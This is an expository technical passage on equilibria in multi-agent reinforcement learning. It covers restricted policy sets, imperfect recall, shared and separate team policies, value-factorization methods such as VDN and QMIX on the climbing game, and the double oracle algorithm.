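Q-learning, one of the most widely used learning algorithms, estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each state and, apart from exploration, plays the action with the highest estimate. Its final policy is therefore deterministic. If two Q-learners settled, each would have learned a best reply to the other's fixed policy, so they would be at a restricted equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium, so two Q-learners playing it can't settle.

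Algorithms such as Nash-Q are affected more directly because they repeatedly calculate an equilibrium as they learn, and this calculation has no solution if the restrictions have removed every equilibrium.

### Why convex sets are enough in one state

Bowling and Veloso prove that a game with one state always has a restricted equilibrium if each agent's policy set is convex. The set of deterministic policies isn't convex, because it contains "always rock" and "always paper" but no mixture of the two.

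Bowling and Veloso (2002) give the proof in an earlier report with the same title. If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's payoff is linear in its own action probabilities. An equal mixture of two policies therefore yields the average of their payoffs, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. The game then meets the conditions of Rosen's theorem on concave games.

For example, suppose agent 1 in rock-paper-scissors must play paper exactly half the time. This rules out the original equilibrium, where each action has probability 1/3. Agent 1 can still mix between two bundles, one half rock and half paper, the other half paper and half scissors. Agent 2 earns the following, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

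| | Agent 1 uses rock and paper | Agent 1 uses paper and scissors |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays rock** | −1/2 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays paper** | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Agent 2 plays scissors** | 0 | 1/2 |

Agent 2 never plays rock, because scissors always earns 1/2 more. In the restricted equilibrium, it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Agent 1 uses the bundle of rock and paper with probability 2/3, so it plays rock 1/3 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/6. Agent 2 earns 1/6 per round.

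### A counterexample with three states

Convex policy sets do not guarantee an equilibrium when a game has several states. In Bowling and Veloso's counterexample, agent 1 chooses between U and D, agent 2 chooses between L and R, and agent 2 loses whatever agent 1 earns. Play alternates between a start state and one of two other states, left and right.

| State | When agent 1 earns 1 | Where play goes next |
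|---|---|---|
| Start | Never | If agent 2 plays L, usually to left; if it plays R, usually to right |
| Left | Agent 1 plays D and agent 2 plays R | Start |
| Right | Agent 1 plays U and agent 2 plays L | Start |

"Usually" means with probability 1 − ε. With a small probability ε, play moves to the opposite state. Agent 1's action in the start state has no effect.

Each agent is restricted to policies with the same action probabilities in all three states. These policy sets are convex, because a mixture of two state-independent policies is also state-independent.

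Suppose ε is 0.1, agent 1 plays U with probability *p* and agent 2 plays L with probability *q*. On each trip from the start state, agent 2 expects to lose

0.1 × [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] + 0.8 × *q*(1 − *q*)

If agent 2 always plays L, it usually reaches the left state, where L is safe, and it loses only 0.1*p*. If it always plays R, it loses 0.1(1 − *p*). If it mixes, it risks choosing L at the start and R on arrival, or the reverse. The final term in the formula measures the resulting loss, which is zero when *q* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The rest of the formula is linear in *q*, so mixing is always worse for agent 2 than at least one of its two deterministic policies. For example, if agent 1 plays U half the time, agent 2 loses 0.05 per trip by always playing L or always playing R, but 0.25 by mixing evenly.

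So agent 2 must play deterministically in any equilibrium. But if it always plays L, agent 1's best reply is always U. Agent 2 then does better with R, agent 1 replies with D, and agent 2 returns to L. The agents cycle as in matching pennies, but here a mixed policy can't end the cycle.

The example depends on the slips. Without them, agent 2 could always play L and never lose anything, and this would be an equilibrium whatever agent 1 did.

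### The step of the proof that fails

The usual proof that an equilibrium exists applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the rule that assigns to each combination of policies the set of best replies to it. Under certain conditions, the theorem guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set of best replies, and such a combination is an equilibrium.

Bowling and Veloso prove that a restricted equilibrium exists whenever both the policy sets and the sets of best replies are convex. In the counterexample, agent 2's set of best replies is not convex when agent 1 plays U half the time, because it contains only always playing L and always playing R. If mixtures of the two were also best replies, both agents mixing evenly would be an equilibrium.

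### Conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

If an agent can choose its action probabilities independently in each state, and the permitted probabilities in each state form a convex set, then its best replies also form a convex set. When two policies are each better in different states, the agent can follow the better one in each state, so it has a policy that is best from every state. Any two such policies have the same value in every state, and so does any mixture of them. Bowling and Veloso prove this for discounted payoffs.

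If agent 2 in the counterexample could choose independently in each state, it would play L in the left state and R in the right state without losing anything, and the game would have an equilibrium.

In one practical case, a group of robots makes choices only when all of them have reached a hallway intersection, and otherwise follows fixed routines. Their choices at different intersections are independent. But Bowling and Veloso concede that most simplifications that make learning feasible in large problems link states.

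Linked states don't prevent an equilibrium if no agent's actions affect the transitions. The probability of being in each state at each step is then fixed, so an agent's total payoff is linear in its policy, as in a game with one state. Bowling and Veloso give the example of a space probe on a set course, where each instrument decides when to collect data. If a coin flip instead of agent 2 chose between left and right in the counterexample, both agents mixing evenly would be an equilibrium.

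These two arguments can be combined when a single agent controls the transitions. That agent must be able to choose independently in each state, while the others need only convex policy sets, because their actions don't affect which state comes next. In one of the paper's examples, a railway company competes with a trucking company. Only the railway can change the tracks, and it does so slowly, whereas the trucking company can adjust quickly. The counterexample also has a single controller, agent 2, but that agent has to use the same probabilities in every state.

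If all the agents receive the same reward, a restricted equilibrium exists even when the policy sets aren't convex. The reward changes continuously with the agents' policies, so some permitted combination gives the highest reward. No agent can gain by deviating from that combination, because its gain would raise the shared reward above the maximum. This argument also covers deterministic policies and agents that each see only part of the state.

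### The learning experiments

Bowling and Veloso tested learning under restrictions in two zero-sum games. Their algorithm, WoLF-PHC, gradually shifts an agent's action probabilities towards a best reply and varies the speed of this shift to allow for the other agent's learning. In some runs, one agent was restricted without the other knowing.

In rock-paper-scissors, the restricted agent had to play paper half the time, as in the example above. The other game was Colonel Blotto, where agent 1 divides four regiments between two battlefields and agent 2 divides three. An agent that sends more regiments to a battlefield than its opponent gains 1 plus the number of regiments it defeats there, and its opponent loses the same amount. Under the restriction, agent 1 chose where to place only two of its regiments, and the other two were placed at random.

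| Game | Restriction on agent 1 | Agent 1's expected payoff | Trials plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | None | 0 | 300,000 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Paper half the time | −1/6 | 300,000 |
| Colonel Blotto | None | 14/9 | 1.2 million |
| Colonel Blotto | Two regiments placed at random | 0 | 300,000 |

In all four cases, the agents' policies converged to the equilibrium, and the unrestricted agent learned to exploit its opponent's limitation. Learning was also faster with the restriction, especially in Colonel Blotto, because the restricted agent had fewer quantities to learn.

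These experiments are an easy test, however, because both games have one state and convex restricted policy sets, which guarantee an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso did not run their algorithm on the counterexample or on any game where a restriction linked several states.

### Agents that forget

An agent that can't tell two situations apart may have forgotten something it once knew. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, and designers sometimes build it in. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mention a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill without storing information about the driver. They also note that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker forgot unimportant details of earlier play so that they could represent the current situation in more detail.

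Their example of a game without an equilibrium is a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, but by then has forgotten the earlier choice. The shot goes to one side only if both choices match, and the shooter and goalkeeper then play a form of matching pennies.

As in matching pennies, neither the shooter nor the goalkeeper can favour one side at an equilibrium. But a shooter who randomises evenly at both moments often makes two choices that don't match. Against a goalkeeper who jumps each way half the time, this shooter gets 0 on average and could get 1 by always choosing the same side.

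An equilibrium exists if the shooter can toss a coin before the game and then follow the result at both moments. The same remedy works in Bowling and Veloso's counterexample. If agent 2 tosses a coin once to choose between always playing L and always playing R, and agent 1 mixes evenly, neither can gain by changing strategy. Agent 2 loses 0.05 per trip on average. However, the agent must remember the result, which is a form of the memory that the restriction was meant to exclude.

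Tewolde and colleagues also show that, whatever policies the agents may use, a two-agent zero-sum game has an equilibrium if and only if the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself equals the least to which agent 2 can hold it. In the counterexample, agent 1 can guarantee itself 0.05 per trip by mixing evenly, but agent 2 has no permitted policy that is sure to hold it below 0.1. Each agent still has a policy that is best in the worst case, but these policies don't form an equilibrium.

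The test can be very hard to apply. Tewolde and colleagues prove that distinguishing games with an equilibrium from those without even an approximate one is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete. Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete problems are the hardest of those that ask whether some choice works against every possible response, and computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems such as the colour games. A proposed equilibrium of a colour game is easy to check, but with imperfect recall, just finding one agent's best reply can be NP-hard.

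Some kinds of forgetting are easier to handle. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) characterises when an equilibrium exists if agents lose information only by forgetting their own earlier actions. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends this class to a larger one that can still be solved in polynomial time.

### Equilibria that only rule out small changes

A weaker kind of equilibrium always exists, even with imperfect recall. In this equilibrium, no agent expects to gain by changing its action on a single visit to a situation, assuming it follows its usual policy on every other visit. Tewolde and colleagues call this a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. They show that it is equivalent to a first-order condition, under which the slope of each agent's payoff is not positive in any permitted direction.

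An agent at such an equilibrium can still do better by changing its whole policy. In a single trip through Bowling and Veloso's counterexample, the condition is met when both agents mix evenly. Agent 2 then loses 0.25. Changing its action on one visit doesn't help, because it doesn't know which state it is in, but playing L on every visit would reduce the loss to 0.05.

A forgetful agent can even fail to coordinate with itself. In another example from Tewolde and colleagues, a single agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets 2 if it chooses right both times, 1 if it chooses left both times, and less if the choices differ. Choosing left twice is a CDT equilibrium, since neither choice is worth changing alone. This remains true if the payoff of 2 is replaced by any larger number, so there is no limit to how much the agent can lose this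 way.

In some games, however, ruling out small improvements also rules out large ones. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) studies agents whose payoffs depend on how often they visit each state and take each action. For example, an agent might want to match an expert's behaviour or explore all the states evenly. The sets of best replies in these games need not be convex, so the proof using Kakutani's theorem fails here too.

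Barakat and colleagues instead prove that an agent's gain from any change of policy is at most a fixed multiple of the best improvement that the slope of its payoff predicts. If the slope predicts no improvement, no change of policy can help, however large. The equilibria are therefore exactly the points where a small step in the direction of higher payoffs leaves every agent's policy unchanged. Such a point exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself and doesn't involve sets of best replies.

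The proof requires that payoffs be concave in the visiting frequencies and that agents can choose their probabilities independently in each state. The counterexample violates the second requirement, so both agents can be at a resting point even though agent 2 would gain from a large change.

If the game also has a potential, agents can find an approximate equilibrium by all following their slopes simultaneously. With exact slopes, they need on the order of 1/ε<sup>2</sup> rounds to reach an average error of ε, where ε is now the most any agent could gain by changing its policy. If they must estimate the slopes from their own play, the experience they need grows roughly as 1/ε<sup>5</sup>.

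### Policies represented by neural networks

A neural network uses the same weights to compute its action probabilities in every state, so adjusting the weights for one state usually changes its behaviour in others. Its policies therefore don't, in general, meet the condition of independent choice.

A network can also lack a best reply. The usual output layer, called softmax, gives every action a positive probability. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such a network can always earn slightly more by increasing its probability of defecting, but it can never reach probability 1. If the weights have no limit, no setting of them is a best reply, so the game has no equilibrium.

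Limits on the weights solve this problem. *DUEL* (2026) trains two models against each other as challenger and solver in tasks with images. It assumes that the weights stay in a closed and bounded set and that the payoff changes continuously with them, so an equilibrium exists by a theorem Glicksberg proved in 1950. To justify the first assumption, the paper cites weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and a cap on gradient size during training.

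But Glicksberg's equilibrium is in mixed strategies, so each side may have to pick one of several networks at random and use it for the whole game. Bowling and Veloso's counterexample meets the same conditions, with *p* and *q* as the weights, and its equilibrium requires agent 2 to choose at random between two policies before play starts. Training normally produces one network for each side, and the theorem doesn't show that any single pair of networks is in equilibrium.

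*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) shows how a single network can sometimes replace the random choice. The proof starts with an equilibrium among weighted averages of networks. It then shows that an average of relatively few networks comes close to this equilibrium, and that one larger network can compute that average. Two individual networks can therefore form an approximate equilibrium.

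Averaging works here because the theorem assumes that the payoff is linear in each network's output when the other network is fixed. Without that assumption, averaging can increase an agent's loss. In the counterexample, averaging the policies "always play L" and "always play R" gives a policy that mixes evenly in every state, which raises agent 2's loss against an evenly mixing opponent from 0.05 to 0.25.

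*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) defines an equilibrium in terms of the agents' policy parameters and cites Fink's theorem for existence. But the theorem covers the full set of policies, so it guarantees an equilibrium among networks only if they can represent one of the equilibria of the unrestricted game. The paper also notes that agents may not learn an equilibrium even if one exists. Some equilibria are unstable when agents follow their payoff gradients, so agents can move away from them even after starting nearby.

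## Teams of learning agents that share a reward

When all agents receive the same reward, some permitted combination of policies is always an equilibrium, as the last section explained. The shared reward is also a potential function, so in a finite game, agents who take turns best-replying must settle on an equilibrium. But it may be a poor one, or one that the team leaves after a small disturbance.

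Restrictions meant to make learning easier can cause both problems. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, too many to try one by one. Designers therefore often give all the agents the same policy, or estimate the team's reward from a separate score for each agent's action.

### One policy for the whole team

Under parameter sharing, a single policy, usually one neural network, controls every agent and learns from all their experience. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this greatly reduces the reward the team can earn. An even number *n* of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise earns nothing. With separate policies, the team can earn 1 every time.

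Suppose instead that every agent chooses 0 with the same probability θ. Each of the two successful combinations has *n*/2 zeros and *n*/2 ones, so the expected reward is

2 × θ<sup>*n*/2</sup> × (1 − θ)<sup>*n*/2</sup>

This is highest when θ(1 − θ) is highest, at θ = 1/2. Each successful combination then has probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so the team earns 2/2<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Number of agents | Best expected reward with separate policies | Best expected reward with one shared policy |
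|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/512, or about 0.002 |

The loss is so large partly because only two particular splits earn anything. If every even split earned 1, ten agents choosing at random would earn about 0.25 on average. The loss also depends on all the agents receiving the same input. A shared policy that also receives each agent's number can assign 0 to agents 1 to 5 and 1 to the others.

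### Why one agent cannot improve a shared policy

With two agents, the team earns 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) uses this game, with 1 added to every payoff, to describe two driverless taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another to work, and if both taxis go the same way, one group is left behind.

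If the agents choose 0 with probabilities *p* and *q*, the expected reward is *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. The best shared policy chooses 0 with probability 1/2 and earns 1/2. If one agent uses this policy, the expected reward is 1/2 whatever the other does, so the shared policy is an equilibrium even when the agents may use different policies.

Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in general for finite games in which all agents get the same payoff. A symmetry of the game is a way of swapping agents that leaves the payoffs unchanged, and a symmetric profile gives the same strategy to agents that the chosen symmetries can swap. If no small change that keeps the profile symmetric raises the expected payoff, the profile is an equilibrium, so no agent can raise the payoff by changing only its own strategy, even by a large amount.

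Suppose one of ten interchangeable agents could raise the team's reward by switching to some action. If all ten independently switch to that action with probability 0.001, exactly one switches about 1 per cent of the time, which helps the team on average. Two or more switch only about 0.0045 per cent of the time. As the probability shrinks, multiple switches become negligible compared with single ones, so a small enough symmetric change raises the expected reward. The original profile was therefore not a local optimum.

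The converse is false. If each group of passengers is large enough to need both taxis, the taxis should choose the same destination. Choosing at random is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst shared policy.

The theorem holds approximately if the payoffs differ slightly between agents or the policy is slightly away from the optimum. It also applies to each of several competing teams while the others' strategies are fixed. But it assumes that an agent can move a little probability to any single action. A policy that draws its actions from a bell curve can't do this, and Emmons and colleagues expect such policies to need a different proof.

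If a designer trains a shared policy to a local optimum and then lets one agent learn a best reply while the others stay fixed, then by the theorem that agent can't raise the team's reward. To raise it, at least two agents have to change.

### When a shared policy is unstable

The two taxis can escape if they change their probabilities in opposite directions. If one chooses 0 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the expected reward in the version without the added 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.52. A small mistake by one taxi is also enough, as at the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, because best replies then lead to a pure equilibrium, where the team earns 1. The instability helps the taxis here, provided that they can keep learning separately.

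Emmons and colleagues show that, in a non-degenerate game, a symmetric local optimum remains a local optimum when agents may use different strategies if and only if it is deterministic. Roughly, a game is non-degenerate if randomising affects the payoff at every mixed equilibrium and if, at every deterministic equilibrium, at most one agent is indifferent between its action and another.

A deterministic shared policy can therefore be stable even if another profile is better. In one example, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If they share a policy, their best chance of the second outcome comes from each choosing *b* a tenth of the time and *c* otherwise, but this succeeds in only 39 per cent of attempts. The best shared policy is for all of them to choose *a*, and no small change by any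 group of robots improves on it. If the second outcome earns 1.01, the team earns only about 1 per cent less with a shared policy than it could with separate ones.

To estimate how common unstable optima are, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 symmetric games for each combination of two to five agents and two to five actions. They searched each game with ten runs of a standard optimiser and ten runs of replicator dynamics, and kept the best symmetric profile found. When the payoffs were random, this profile was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the size of the game. In games designed to reward identical actions, it was always deterministic. How common the problem is in applications therefore depends on whether the agents need to divide up tasks.

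A single run found the best symmetric profile 93 per cent of the time in some small random games but only 24 per cent of the time in the hardest cases. With ten runs, at least one found it 87 per cent of the time or more.

### Separate policies, updated one after another

Separate policies remove the restriction, but agents that improve their policies simultaneously can make the team worse off. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents each choose a number, and the reward is the product. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve and learns only the curve's mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625, and each agent may move its mean by at most 1 per update.

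Agent 1 raises its mean to 0.75 because its partner's mean is positive. At the same time, agent 2 lowers its mean to −0.75 because agent 1's mean is negative. Either move alone would have raised the reward to 0.1875, but together they lower it to −0.5625. If both agents update again in the same way, they return to where they started. They can repeat this cycle endlessly, as can two stag hunters who reply simultaneously from (Stag, Hare).

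If agent 1 updates first and agent 2 takes the result into account, agent 2 raises its mean to 1.25, and the expected reward becomes 0.9375. Kuba and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. In each round, the agents update one at a time in a random order. Each looks for a policy that improves on its old one, given the new policies of the agents before it and the old policies of those after it. A penalty discourages large policy changes.

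The agents' successive gains add up to the team's estimated gain, whatever form the reward takes. Each agent can avoid a loss by keeping its old policy, so no term in the sum has to be negative after the penalty is subtracted. Kuba and colleagues use this to prove that the team's expected reward never falls. The policies also approach a set of equilibria if every order of updates has a fixed positive chance of occurring. The proofs assume exact calculations and policies that give every action at least a small probability, but the practical versions, HATRPO and HAPPO, use estimates from samples.

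The 2021 experiments gave mixed support for separate policies. On three maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which teams of units fight in a video game, the new methods and a leading method with a shared policy all won 100 per cent of battles. Kuba and colleagues concluded that a shared policy was sufficient on these maps and that the tasks were too easy to reveal differences between the methods.

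Results were different on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot, such as one leg. HATRPO and HAPPO got higher rewards than methods with shared policies, and the gap grew with the number of agents. To find out why, Kuba and colleagues changed one part of HATRPO at a time on two tasks, one with two agents and the other with six. Sharing parameters or fixing the order of updates lowered the final reward, especially with six agents, though both versions still beat the older shared-policy method. HATRPO also beat older methods that updated separate policies without taking turns, so separate policies alone did not explain its advantage.

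*Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) develops two variants of HATRPO, called HATRPO-W and HATRPO-G, that constrain the agents' policy changes jointly, and tests them on Multi-Agent MuJoCo. A method that never lowers the team's reward can still get stuck at a poor equilibrium, because it can't pass through worse policies to reach a better one.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that has become a standard example of this problem. Agent 1 chooses a row, agent 2 chooses a column, and both receive the number in the table.

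| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but agents that are still exploring rarely discover that row 1 and column 1 are good choices. Against a partner that chooses at random, rows 1, 2 and 3 average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, and columns 1, 2 and 3 average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore prefer their third action, and together they earn 5.

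From there, agent 1's best reply to column 3 is row 2, which raises the reward to 6. Agent 2's best reply to row 2 is column 2, which raises it to 7. Neither agent can then gain by switching alone, and if only one switches to its part of the best outcome, both get −30.

In this error, called relative overgeneralization, an agent prefers an action that does fairly well against many of its partner's actions to one that does best when the partner chooses the right action. In the climbing game, if agent 2 splits its remaining choices evenly between columns 2 and 3, row 1 is agent 1's best reply only if agent 2 chooses column 1 more than 61 per cent of the time.

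Claus and Boutilier studied two kinds of Q-learner. An independent learner estimates a value for each of its own actions and ignores its partner. A joint-action learner estimates a value for every combination of actions and tracks how often its partner has chosen each action. Both kinds gradually explore less.

The agents in the climbing-game experiment followed the path described above and settled at 7 within about 2,500 rounds. The timing depends on how much the agents explore. Suppose each agent chooses an action uniformly at random a fraction ε of the time. Agent 1 leaves row 3 only once ε falls below 12 per cent, because until then its partner's random choice of column 1 makes row 2 too risky. Agent 2 leaves column 3 only once ε is below about 8 per cent.

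A joint-action learner that knows the whole table can still miss the cell worth 11, because it weighs each action by what it expects its partner to do. Claus and Boutilier prove that both kinds of learner eventually reach an equilibrium with near certainty if they keep trying every action while exploring less and less. The theorem does not guarantee the best equilibrium, and reaching any equilibrium can take a very long time.

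In a second game, the outcome depends on the size of a penalty *k*.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, row 2 looks best whenever *k* is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that with a penalty of −100, the agents were virtually certain to settle on an outcome of 2, and that smaller penalties made an outcome of 10 more likely.

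One remedy is for joint-action learners to be optimistic and judge each action by the highest reward it could bring. In the climbing game, this makes row 1 and column 1 look best, and the agents earn 11. But in the penalty game, the first and third actions look equally good, and agents that choose between them independently choose mismatched actions half the time. In an experiment with a penalty of −10, purely optimistic agents did poorly. Agents that also considered how likely their partner was to choose the matching action reached 10 every time. Claus and Boutilier considered these experiments preliminary.

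### Splitting the team's value into individual scores

Value factorization is a common way to train a team centrally when its agents must later act separately. During training, an algorithm learns a score for each agent's actions and combines the scores into an estimate of the team's total reward. Afterwards, each agent chooses its own highest-scoring action. With ten agents and five actions each, this takes 50 scores per situation instead of almost 10 million values for joint actions.

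For this to work, the agents' separate choices must together form the joint action with the highest estimated value, a requirement known as the individual-global-max principle. VDN, an early method, meets this requirement by estimating the team's value as the sum of the agents' scores. The later QMIX allows any monotonic combining function, meaning that raising one agent's score never lowers the team's estimated value.

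These methods leave every action available but restrict what the team can learn about them. If row 1 has a higher score than row 2, a monotonic function must give row 1 at least as high a value as row 2 whatever agent 2 does. But in the climbing game, row 1 is better with column 1 and row 2 is better with column 2. No monotonic function can represent this, or any other reward where an agent's ranking of two actions depends on its partner's choice.

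If the agents try all nine combinations equally often, VDN's best fit to the climbing game is as follows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −9.2 | −10.6 | 0.8 |
| **Row 2** | −8.6 | −9.9 | 1.4 |
| **Row 3** | −1.2 | −2.6 | 8.8 |

The highest estimate is for row 3 and column 3, which actually earns 5 and is not an equilibrium. The best outcome earns 11 but has an estimate of −9.2. QMIX can fit the rewards more closely, but its best fit still gives row 3 and column 3 the highest estimate, 5, and estimates the best outcome at 4.25.

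The fit changes when agents mostly play their highest-scoring actions, because most of the data then come from those actions. If the agents explore independently, VDN's best fit ranks each agent's actions by their average reward against the partner's current behaviour. VDN therefore makes the same comparisons as independent learners, and if exploration is rare, it also moves from 5 to 7 and stops there.

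Similar rewards arise in maintenance. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) examines a game in which two agents each look after one component and choose whether to repair it. When the components are redundant, so that one can do the work of both, repairing one may be enough.

Suppose the team loses 10 if neither agent repairs, 2 if one does and 4 if both do. Each agent should repair only if the other does not, which a monotonic function can't represent. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the team loses 3 on average when a given agent repairs and 6 when it does nothing. Under VDN, both agents then repair, and the team loses 4 instead of 2.

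### Richer value functions

Several methods published between 2019 and 2022 keep the individual scores but relax the restriction. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why these methods can still settle on poor actions. Earlier proofs mostly showed that agents would keep the best joint action if they had already found it. Tao and colleagues examine what happens from other starting points.

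In these methods, the team's current choice affects the next fit, for example by determining which errors count most. The new fit may change the team's choice, which changes the fit again. A joint action is stable if the team still chooses it after refitting. It is strongly stable if the team chooses it under every best fit, and weakly stable if the team does so under only some. A method is guaranteed to find the best joint action only if that action is strongly stable and no other action is stable.

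Tao and colleagues find that three well-known methods fail this test in different ways.

| Method | How it relaxes the restriction | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| WQMIX | Gives less weight to errors on joint actions that seem no better than the current choice | In some games, the best joint action is not a stable point |
| QPLEX | Adds a term that can only lower the estimated value | Some worse joint actions are also stable points |
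| ResQ | Adds a term that can only lower the estimated value and is zero at the current choice | The best joint action is only weakly stable, so the team may find it and then lose it |

Their alternative, multi-round value factorization, makes poor actions unstable one after another. Each round subtracts the reward of the joint action chosen in the previous round and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose the first round of the climbing game ends at 7. In the second round, the joint action of row 1 and column 1 is worth 4 and every other joint action is worth 0. Row 1 is now at least as good for agent 1 as any other row, whatever agent 2 does, and the same holds for agent 2 and column 1. A monotonic function can represent this table exactly, and the agents find the best outcome.

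If every round improves on the last, enough rounds lead to the best joint action. But the method relies on a good estimate of the joint reward to decide what to subtract and what to clip, and extra rounds add computation. Tao and colleagues report that it outperformed leading methods on the StarCraft benchmark and on predator–prey tasks, where agents must coordinate to catch prey. The predator–prey tasks are the more relevant test, because Tao and colleagues describe the StarCraft tasks as nearly monotonic.

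*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the monotonicity requirement. The combining function may then learn every reward correctly while the individual scores are misleading. In the climbing game, for instance, the function could correctly assign 5 to the pair of row 3 and column 3 and 11 to the best pair, but if row 3 and column 3 had the highest individual scores, each agent would still choose its third action.

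Hu and colleagues acknowledge that when agents explore uniformly at random, nothing in the training favours scores that lead to the right choices. They claim that this changes if agents mostly play their highest-scoring actions. According to their theorem, a perfect fit is then stable if its scores lead to the best joint action and unstable if they are misleading. The theorem covers games with one state and a single best joint action, and assumes each agent has a unique highest-scoring action.

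The argument for instability has two problems. First, the training loss in the analysis is an average of squared errors, so it can't fall below zero, which is the loss of a perfect fit. A process that only ever lowers the loss would therefore stay at a perfect fit, however misleading the scores are. Second, the proof in the main text includes the claim that if the agents' choice is not the best one, some change to one agent's scores leads to a better choice. This is false in the climbing game when the agents earn 7, because both would have to switch to earn 11.

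The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. Hu and colleagues report that QMIX without the monotonicity requirement reliably found the best joint action in small matrix games when agents mostly played their highest-scoring actions. It also outperformed monotonic methods on harder benchmarks. One possible explanation is that agents that start with poor scores correct them before the fit becomes perfect, but the stability theorem covers only what happens near a perfect fit.

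## Algorithms that add best replies to a small game

One way to deal with too many joint actions is to split a team's value into separate scores. Another is to start each agent with one or two strategies and add others only when they are best replies. The agents play a restricted game throughout, but each added strategy loosens the restriction.

### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied how to plan a robot's route past sensors that an adversary had hidden. There are too many routes to list, but standard route-finding methods quickly find the best one against any given mix of sensor positions. An oracle is a procedure that returns a best reply, and the double oracle algorithm uses one for each agent.

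The algorithm starts with an arbitrary strategy for each agent and repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium, mixed if necessary, of the restricted game that contains only the strategies collected so far.
2. Search each agent's full strategy set for a best reply to the other's part in that equilibrium.
3. Add any reply that is not yet in the collection. If both replies are already there, stop.

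In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the algorithm runs as follows if both agents start with only Rock.

| Round | Strategies each agent has | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best reply in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Both play Rock | Paper, which earns 1 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Both play Paper | Scissors, which earns 1 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Each plays all three equally often | Nothing earns more than 0 |

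The algorithm eventually stops, because every round except the last adds a strategy and there are finitely many strategies. When it stops, each agent's collection contains a best reply, from its full set, to the other agents' equilibrium mixtures. The agent's own equilibrium mixture earns at least as much as anything in the collection, so it is a best reply in the full game too. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoffs, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm finds.

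Rock-paper-scissors is a bad case for the algorithm, which has to add every strategy. If the game had 97 more moves that all lost to rock, paper and scissors, the algorithm would still stop in the third round without adding any of them. In one of the robot problems, with 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues found a solution in 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the whole game took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran short of memory.

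### Stopping at Hare

The argument about stopping also holds when the game is not zero-sum, but the equilibria may then have different payoffs. If both players in a stag hunt start with only Hare, the restricted game has one profile, (Hare, Hare). The best reply to Hare in the full game is Hare, so the algorithm stops in the first round and never calculates the payoffs for (Stag, Stag).

The stopping test checks that neither agent can gain by switching alone. (Stag, Stag) also passes, and the algorithm stops there if both agents start with Stag. If one starts with Stag and the other with Hare, each adds the strategy it lacks, and the restricted game becomes the full game. The result then depends on which of the three equilibria the solver returns in the first step, since all three, including the mixed one, pass the test.

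A random start does not help the algorithm reach (Stag, Stag). If the only initial strategy is to choose Stag or Hare with equal probability, the best reply is Hare. Hare then does better than random play whether the partner plays Hare or at random, so the next equilibrium is (Hare, Hare) and the algorithm stops. The same happens in every symmetric two-strategy coordination game with a risk-dominant equilibrium, because the risk-dominant strategy is by definition the best reply to a random partner. Large populations whose members make rare errors also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

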